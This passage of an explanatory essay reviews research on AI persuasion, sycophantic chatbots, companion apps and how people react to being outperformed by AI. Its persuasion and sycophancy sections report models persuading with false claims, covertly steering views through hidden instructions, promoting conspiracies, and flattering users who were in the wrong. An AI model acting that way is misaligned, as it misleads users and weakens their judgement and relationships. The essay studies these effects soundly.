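*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

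The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

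| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and 21 pence more after talking to an AI system.

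The AI won mainly by writing more. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

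People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a language model, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI had no real opinions or could not change them, which would make arguing with it pointless.

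In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is hard to apply when someone receives 37 claims in 15 minutes and can't tell which are false. True claims also have no reliable advantage over false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The conversations could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief, so a model's effect on what people believe depends heavily on who writes its instructions.

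### Eight weeks of hints

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to engage with an argument, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds while they used it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

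Eight weeks of hints moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from chance. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale combining three questions, the hints had a barely detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason is that the hints were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings for it. But this explains only part of the difference. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If those people account for the whole effect, their views shifted by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard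 deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The hints were also short, at about 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation, and they usually came while the user was thinking about something else. The effects of some hints had weeks to fade before the researchers measured them, whereas they measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. That delay can make a large difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to almost nothing.

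Participants noticed even this restrained campaign. Compared with people who had the ordinary chatbot, they rated their chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also lose more customers.

The two papers suggest that AI strongly influences people who discuss a subject with it at length but has little influence on people who came to it for something else. Few people discuss elections with it. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in everyday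 use.

That is somewhat reassuring about elections, but an effect too small to detect in a survey could still decide a close vote. Velez and colleagues also changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

Personal advice is different because the user raises the subject, supplies the facts and stays for the answer. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In such conversations, a chatbot can do harm just by agreeing with the user's view, and rarely has to argue for a different one.

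### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The way developers train chatbots can produce it unintentionally. They first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In a common method, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often.

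This process can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer an agreeable answer to a candid one 55% of the time. In the usual scoring model, the difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

score difference = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

In its standard form, the training would ideally multiply the chatbot's odds of giving the agreeable answer by *e* raised to the power of (score difference ÷ *β*), where *β* sets how closely the chatbot has to stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose only 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, which gives a score difference of about 0.2, and *β* is 0.1. The odds then rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to give the two answers equally often would now give the agreeable one about 88% of the time.

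Real training is more complicated, and raters also reward accuracy. But they judge an answer when they read it, and a user who loses a friend by following bad advice rarely comes back to change her rating. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said the update had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Taking the user's side

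In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Their 11,587 test messages included ordinary requests for advice, statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

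On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps, since people's endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The researchers got similar results when they compared the models with people other than Reddit users, who may be harsh judges. The models included GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so the exact figure may no longer hold.

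The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who got the sycophantic replies differed from those who got the critical ones.

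| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

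These experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism, because they had no neutral version. Much of the difference may come from people becoming readier to apologise after a chatbot tells them they were wrong. It is also unclear who should have apologised in the real conflicts. A chatbot that criticised every participant would have misled any who were in the right.

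Participants in the experiments rated the sycophantic replies as better, even though those replies made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot's competence and morals more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. As with AI moral advice, participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much. A company that makes its chatbot more candid therefore risks losing users to one that doesn't.

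### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) fixed the problem with the comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it in 12 sessions over three weeks.

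By the end, participants with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by other people, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions.

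The differences are small, and the researchers listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. But because participants were assigned at random, a tendency for unhappy people to seek out flattering machines probably doesn't explain the result.

People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. In another of the experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

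### A partner with no needs

In the three-week experiment, people's satisfaction with their friends and families differed although nothing suggests that the friends and families did. Interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in 1959, offers an explanation. In simplified form, it distinguishes two things about a relationship:

satisfaction = what the relationship provides − what the person has come to expect

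dependence = what the relationship provides − what the best alternative would provide

A chatbot that listens patiently at any hour could raise people's expectations and so make them less satisfied with a friend who is sometimes tired or distracted. It could also become a better alternative to the friend, so that they depend on the friend less. The experiment's results are consistent with both predictions. In a separate study of 592 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough.

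The theory also helps explain what a companion chatbot can't provide. In a friendship, each person's choices affect the other, and their interests sometimes clash. When someone gets out of bed at two in the morning to collect a stranded friend, she gives up sleep, and the friend learns that he matters to her. A chatbot's replies at that hour may be kind and helpful, but it gives up nothing to send them, so they don't show that it has put the user ahead of anything else. The user also never has to make room for the chatbot's needs, so he misses both the practice of doing so and the satisfaction of being needed.

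Feeling better after a conversation is therefore an incomplete measure of its effects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* makes a similar point about therapy. Therapists try to build a patient's capacity for relationships, empathy and resilience, and don't necessarily aim for the patient to leave a session less lonely.

People can lose a chatbot companion when the company that makes it closes or changes the product. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports on Mike, whose companion Anne disappeared in 2023 when the app Soulmate shut down. He said he felt he was losing the love of his life. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes similar grief among users of the companion app Replika when the company abruptly changed or ended their relationships with its chatbots. Even if a chatbot has no needs, its maker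 needs revenue, and users have no say when the maker's interests conflict with theirs.

Companies can also influence how much users see an AI system as a partner. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either a short video about language models or no video. People who saw the models presented as companions credited them with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than people who saw them presented as machines or tools. The researchers got the same result with 604 people nine months later.

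### Comfort and loneliness

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when people felt heard. It also describes a paradox in longer use, in which people turn to a chatbot because they are lonely and then drift further from the people around them.

The randomised trials have found little lasting benefit or harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on participants' relationships with other people. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. But with so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. People who use a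 companion because a researcher asks them to may also never grow as attached as people who seek one out.

In a larger trial, reported in *How AI and human behaviors shape psychosocial effects of extended chatbot use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks, but let them decide how long to chat each day. People who chatted more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Because participants chose how much to chat, this doesn't show that chatting made them lonelier. Someone having a bad month might both chat more and see fewer friends.

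The evidence from longer periods has the same weakness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with different personalities, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. Those who used them intensively at the end reported lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being.

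That pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but it doesn't establish that they do. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. A user whose friends had moved away might have become unhappy and turned to the chatbot for company. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey.

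The link is also weak. Users who were one standard deviation more engaged with chatbots spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations through less time with people. A few people could still be seriously harmed, but an average this small doesn't suggest that companion chatbots do most users much harm.

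A person can be both comforted by an AI and dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a group that other researchers call "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness than other users but more signs of problematic use. In Petrova (2026), *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, emotionally expressive companions were associated with better mental health and worse offline relationships. A survey that asked such users only whether they felt better would miss the problematic use and the worse relationships.

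So far, there is fairly good evidence that AI companions comfort people in the short term, and weak evidence that typical users become lonelier over a year. The best evidence of harm to relationships comes from the three-week experiment on flattery, where the harm was small and people saw no less of each other. No randomised trial has lasted long enough to show how a companion affects someone over several years.

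### Would people stop needing one another?

Even if AI companions only benefited their users, they might change how much people matter to each other. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a talk that its author calls speculative, predicts that advanced AI will make people depend less and less on one another. It argues that the greatest effects will come from tools that serve human interests too well, rather than from machines that threaten human survival.

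The argument starts from the idea that people are considerate partly because they need each other. A man stays on good terms with his neighbour because he may one day want advice, company or help with a leaking roof. If machines supply all of these more reliably and he owes nothing in return, he has less reason to forgive the neighbour's loud music. With a better alternative available, people depend less on one another. This can happen even if they still prefer humans to machines, as long as they turn to a machine a little more often when a friend is busy.

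Some of the harm would fall on people other than the user. When a woman takes her troubles to a chatbot, she may get good advice, but the friend she used to call loses those conversations and perhaps the feeling that somebody relies on him. He could become lonelier without ever using AI himself. The trials described above could not have detected this, because they measured loneliness only in the participants. To detect it, researchers would have to compare whole schools or towns that had companion chatbots with similar ones that didn't.

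One objection is that people have never stayed together only out of need. Pensions and insurance already do much of what grown children once did for their parents, yet most people still visit their parents. Need can also keep people in relationships they should leave. On Thibaut and Kelley's account, a wife with no income of her own may stay with a cruel husband because every alternative is worse, and better alternatives would let her leave. If people stayed only out of affection, they might have fewer but kinder relationships.

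This objection is strongest for relationships that already exist. People seldom start out with affection for each other. They often come to like each other because they have to share an office or look after each other's children. If machines removed most of those occasions, less affection might develop. The finding that people who used a flattering chatbot saw their friends as often as before is mildly reassuring, but it covers three weeks with a model from 2024.

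The most common reply is that some users have no one else. Santa Clara University's *Can AI really care?* notes that stigma and cost keep many people out of therapy. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and, in results published in 2024, reported that 30 credited the chatbot with halting their suicidal thoughts. Nobody knows what would have happened to those students without it, but the realistic alternative for someone in that position may be no help at all.

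The reply is persuasive for people who would otherwise be alone, but it hardly applies to the many users who have friends and family and might gradually see less of them. It also assumes that isolated people would stay isolated without an AI companion, and only some would. A user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Taking the AI away would not give this person a friend, and a ban on companions would hurt such users first. But the sadness suggests that the AI had not replaced human company, and a companion that made its users less inclined to look for that company would harm them even while comforting them.

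## What happens to people who are surpassed at what they do best?

People judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with those around them. A translator who has long been the best in her town may now find that everyone she knows has a better translator on their phone. Social psychologists were studying how people react to being outdone decades before machines could outdo them.

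### When someone else's success hurts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser set out the self-evaluation maintenance model, which assumes that people want to think well of themselves. If a man's sister wins a prize for playing the cello and he has no interest in music, he can share in the glory. If he is a cellist too, her prize may make him feel like a failure. Both reactions are stronger when the two people are close. In simplified form:

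pride = closeness × performance gap × (1 − relevance)

hurt = closeness × performance gap × relevance

Relevance ranges from 0, for a skill that has nothing to do with how someone sees himself, to 1, for a skill that defines him. Hurt outweighs pride when relevance is above one half.

People who are surpassed can protect themselves by growing less close to the person who surpassed them, by caring less about the skill, or by narrowing the gap. Some narrow it by hindering the other person. In an experiment that Tesser and Jonathan Smith published in 1980, people gave clues to a friend and to strangers in a word game. They gave their friends easier clues than they gave strangers when the researchers presented it as just a game, but harder ones when it was presented as a test of important abilities.

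Under the model, losing to a machine should hurt less than losing to a colleague, because few people feel close to a machine. It should hurt most for people whose identity depends on the skill, and more for everyone as machines become more like companions. But the gap in ability can be far larger than any between colleagues. Under the simplified formula, losing to a machine that feels a tenth as close as a colleague but is ten times as far ahead hurts just as much.

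The formula probably stops applying at that point, because people tend to compare themselves with others of roughly similar ability. People don't feel humiliated by a crane that can lift more than they can. If they eventually see a more capable system the same way, they should mind most while it is overtaking them, and people who take up the skill later should mind much less.

### Losing to a machine in the laboratory

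People seem to find it less hurtful to lose their job to a machine than to another person. The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) describes 11 studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. Most participants thought it was worse for workers in general to lose their jobs to robots than to other people, but would rather be replaced by a robot themselves. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found that being replaced by a robot threatened people's self-worth less but their economic future more. Many of the studies used imagined scenarios, though people who had recently become unemployed reacted in the same way.

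A machine can make people feel inadequate. In *Who's Better?*, Yaar and Erel had 66 students look for symbols on ten cardboard cubes while a robot dog searched the same cubes for different symbols. A hidden researcher controlled the robot so that it finished before, after or at the same time as the student. Students who worked beside the faster robot reported lower self-esteem than the other two groups, and one of them said, "The robot made me question myself." They also counted their symbols less accurately than students beside the slower robot.

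Tesser's model doesn't predict this, since hardly anyone's identity depends on finding symbols on boxes. Perhaps the students treated the task as a test of general competence. The study also had no comparison group that worked alone, so the faster robot may not have lowered anyone's self-esteem. Yaar and Erel suggest that students expected the robot to beat them and felt better when it didn't, which would explain why tying with it was as good for their self-esteem as winning.

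People who lose to a machine may respond by distancing themselves from it. *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes an experiment in which 797 people imagined tying with or finishing behind a human or AI opponent in a poker tournament. They were generally more willing to work with an AI opponent than a human one on an unrelated task. But when they imagined losing to the AI, they trusted its goodwill less and thought it less competent. Thinking an AI less competent because it won makes little sense, but it does make the defeat easier to dismiss.

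Others try harder. In *Human vs. machine* (2020), people who believed an artificial agent had outperformed them did better on later tasks, provided they hadn't felt threatened or uncomfortable.

People can become more confident when they compare themselves with machines they think are inferior. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, ran 11 experiments with 6,801 people. Participants who thought AI had made a joke, story, poem or picture became more confident that they could make one themselves, and more willing to try, than participants who thought a person had made it. This difference was smaller for fact-based tasks, where people already considered AI at least their equal. The effect depends on a low opinion of AI's creativity, so it should shrink or reverse if that opinion improves.

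None of these experiments involved people losing at something they had devoted their lives to.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in history, at the board game Go by four games to one. Lee had expected to win every game. Within a year, anyone could download a comparable program and use it to analyze their own games. Professionals had recorded their moves for decades, so researchers can compare how they played before and after AlphaGo.

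Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen:

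decision quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If the Go program KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97% for quality. Average move quality hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Players began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. New moves had previously been about 0.61 percentage points worse than familiar ones, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The gap then shrank to about 0.09 points, because familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11.

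Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the machine's moves. When they looked only at moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, they found a similar improvement. Players also improved at moves 21 to 50, by which time nearly every game had reached a position that nobody had seen before, and at replying to opponents who had just played a move KataGo did not recommend. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if they had been played before 2016. The rise in novelty barely changed, even though many memorised moves would no longer have counted as new.

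These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out a large role for it. A player might have memorised the second-best move, or the move a different program ranks first. Go players also memorise patterns for one corner of the board, which they can use even when the position on the whole board is new.

### Who improved, and did everyone start playing alike?

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals between 2015 and 2019. Before the first public release of a strong program, in February 2017, the average move left a player with a chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's choice would have. After the release, that gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game reduced their chance of winning by less than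 before.

Younger professionals improved more than older ones. They were also quicker to use the programs, which fits the idea that the programs caused the improvement, but they may improve faster for other reasons too. Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to AI. Even so, it is hard to think of anything else that could have ended 66 years of stagnation just then.

In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), the same four researchers, Choi, Kang and colleagues, later studied the standard sequences that players use to begin in each corner. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most popular patterns had made up 8–13% of those played for about 15 years, but their share rose as high as 37% after strong programs became available. Players had almost never used the pattern that became the most popular.

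The researchers also calculated a concentration index, the chance that two corners picked at random from the same year follow the same pattern. It rose from about 0.5% to 5%, as if players had gone from choosing equally among 200 patterns to choosing equally among 20. The best players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth.

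Go games therefore became less like past games and more like others from the same year. This can happen if everyone abandons the old openings for the same few new ones. Games may still vary more in their later stages. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on these later stages, which they can't prepare with a program.

Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, thinks AI's main lesson was flexibility. Players had expected to copy its patterns, but they learned that they could break off almost any pattern early when something elsewhere on the board mattered more. That would help explain how players could share so many corner patterns and still reach new positions so quickly.

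### What the players say

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. Tesser's model makes this reaction understandable in someone whose identity depended on being the best, although Lee had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professionals' association.

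Most other professionals kept playing. Nearly all of them had always known that someone played better than they did, and AlphaGo didn't change their rank among human players. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost all five formal games against an earlier version of AlphaGo in October 2015. He continued to practise against it, and *Wired* reported that within months he had risen from 633rd in the world to the 300s.

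Lee's later comments are mixed. He told Google in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that Go had become even more popular in Korea after the match. In an interview for The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he took some pride in AlphaGo, pointing out that humans created both it and the game, but he worried that people no longer felt the awe they once had for creativity and originality.

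By March 2026, Lee Sedol was talking about an "era of collaboration" and hoped that AI would make Go easier to learn, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. He was demonstrating an AI company's product at its event, so this may not be his full opinion. In July he was less cheerful. *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) quotes him saying that "conviction, philosophy and narrative are things only humans have".

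Younger Korean professionals have grown up with the programs. Asia Business Daily reports that AI is now involved in 70–80% of the national team's training. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals practise the moves AI suggests rather than developing their own style, and Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, matches its choice more than 37% of the time. He could match the AI this often without copying it. A study by Shin et al. found that about 40% of the early moves professionals had made since 1950 matched KataGo's choice, though most of those players had never seen a strong program.

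In July 2026, Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo, each with a two-stone advantage, which Morse puts at about 18 points. Another strong program, FineArt, usually wins about 90% of its games when it gives professionals that handicap. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. The organisers had switched off some of the features that make KataGo stronger in handicap games.

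In the second game he played a long and very complicated corner sequence without a mistake because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. But he also had to judge unfamiliar positions for hours afterwards. Morse describes such games as less about beating the machine than about making sure nothing goes badly wrong. A handicap gives the player a goal he can reach and lets people see how far human play has come without pretending that the two sides are equal.

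The sponsors, Korean businessmen who follow the game, plan to hold a match every year. They hope to make KataGo gradually stronger, which only makes sense if they expect humans to keep improving too.

### Chess became more popular

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, in 1997, and phones can now beat any grandmaster. Yet far more people play and watch chess online now than in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess site, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022.

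Chess has gained players mostly for reasons other than strong programs, including cheap internet access, the pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. But the programs did make the game easier to follow, because a beginner watching a broadcast can see at a glance who is winning. They also made cheating easy, which has led to bitter accusations among top players.

Chess programs play each other online at a higher standard than any human, but far fewer people watch them than watch grandmasters. Spectators want to see someone under pressure find a good move or miss it, and a program doesn't feel the pressure of a player who could lose a title they have wanted since childhood.

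Chess has also had trouble with uniformity, because professionals memorise long, computer-checked openings. Magnus Carlsen and others have promoted Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Go players could do something similar if they tired of the same few corner sequences.

### Mathematicians and their theorems

Mathematicians can't compete in a separate human league, because once an AI system has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal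 of understanding.

Mathematicians were saying similar things to the 2026 declaration long before AI could prove anything important. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians' real task was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that producing theorems was only part of it. The declaration may comfort its signatories, but this history makes it harder to accept a cynical reading based on Tesser's model, which predicts that people who have lost their lead will defend themselves by deciding that the skill never mattered much.

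It is also partly a complaint about incentives. Universities and prize committees have long rewarded people for solving hard problems, because a solution used to be good evidence that the person understood the problem. If AI can provide the solution, that evidence is much weaker.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allow authors and reviewers to use AI for the 2027 conference, but they limit each author to five submissions, make the submissions public, and require a video of an author explaining each one. Their reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at the two previous conferences. A video is easier to fake than a live examination, but it at least rewards authors for understanding their papers.

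Mathematicians also disagree with companies over who should get the credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI lists the company as the author of its papers, and Anthropic lists its model Claude.

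This matters to mathematicians' careers as well as their pride, because a young researcher gets a job on the strength of her publications. If she spends a year making sense of a machine's proof and receives no credit for it, she may have to put being first ahead of understanding to get a job. If AI also becomes better than people at explaining proofs, mathematicians can still understand mathematics for its own sake, but universities may see less reason to pay them for it.

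### Playing for an audience and working for an employer

Go and chess professionals lost their supremacy but kept their opponents, their rankings and most of their income. Many workers could lose the equivalent of all of these at once. A chess fan pays to see a human play, but a firm that needs a contract translated usually wants only the translation. If a machine can translate better for less, the firm has little reason to care how hard or satisfying a person would find the work.

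Some jobs are more like chess, in that people still want a human to do them. People go to concerts although recordings are often more polished, and Qin and colleagues' analysis suggests that they are less willing to accept AI where they want personal treatment. But only a limited number of people can earn a living this way, because spectators mostly pay to see the best, and a few hundred grandmasters are enough for a worldwide audience.

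The games also don't show the difference between being good at something and being useful. Other people don't depend on a chess player's moves, so the player loses no purpose when a machine finds better ones. But a radiologist who knows that the software would have found the tumour anyway may feel that her work no longer matters, even if she keeps her salary.

An experiment by Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec, published in 2008, suggests how discouraging it could be to feel superfluous. They paid people a gradually falling amount for each Lego figure they built. People built 10.6 figures on average before giving up when the researchers set the finished ones aside, but 7.2 at the same rates of pay when the researchers took each one apart in front of them while they built the next. Having a machine do the work better is less blatant than having someone undo it, so the effect might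 be smaller, but people would feel it for years rather than an hour.

### What losing work does to people

Unemployment is bad for most people's mental health. In *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009), Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of more than 300 studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Some of the difference arises because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. But in studies that followed people over time, their distress tended to rise when they lost work and fall when they found it again.

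Money explains part of this. Paul and Moser found larger effects in countries with weak protection for the unemployed. The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job also structures people's days and gives them regular contact with others, a shared purpose, a position in society and something to do. She had seen people lose these things in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. The villagers had more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before.

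A professional Go player still has nearly everything on Jahoda's list, which may be why being surpassed has done so little visible harm to the profession. A translator whose clients have all switched to AI may have lost all of it. The Munich researchers' results suggest that she would feel less of a failure than if a human rival had taken her clients, but would worry more about finding new ones. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concludes that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than restored self-esteem. This is good advice only if employers will still pay for those skills by the time she has learned them.

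Retirement shows that people can live without paid work and not be miserable. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people from unemployment into retirement. These people's life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired, even though they still weren't working. The researchers attribute the rise to society expecting unemployed people, but not pensioners, to have a job.

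Part of the misery of unemployment may come from failing to do what everyone else does, in which case it should ease when many people are out of work together. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found some evidence for this in Britain, where losing a job was less damaging to men's well-being in regions with high unemployment. But most of the villagers in Marienthal lost their work at the same time, and they still became apathetic. They were also very poor, whereas German pensioners have a secure income and decades of work to look back on. A 25-year-old whom no employer had ever needed would have as much free time as a pensioner but no working life to look back on, and might have no income either.

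## Do people come to see capable machines as a rival group?

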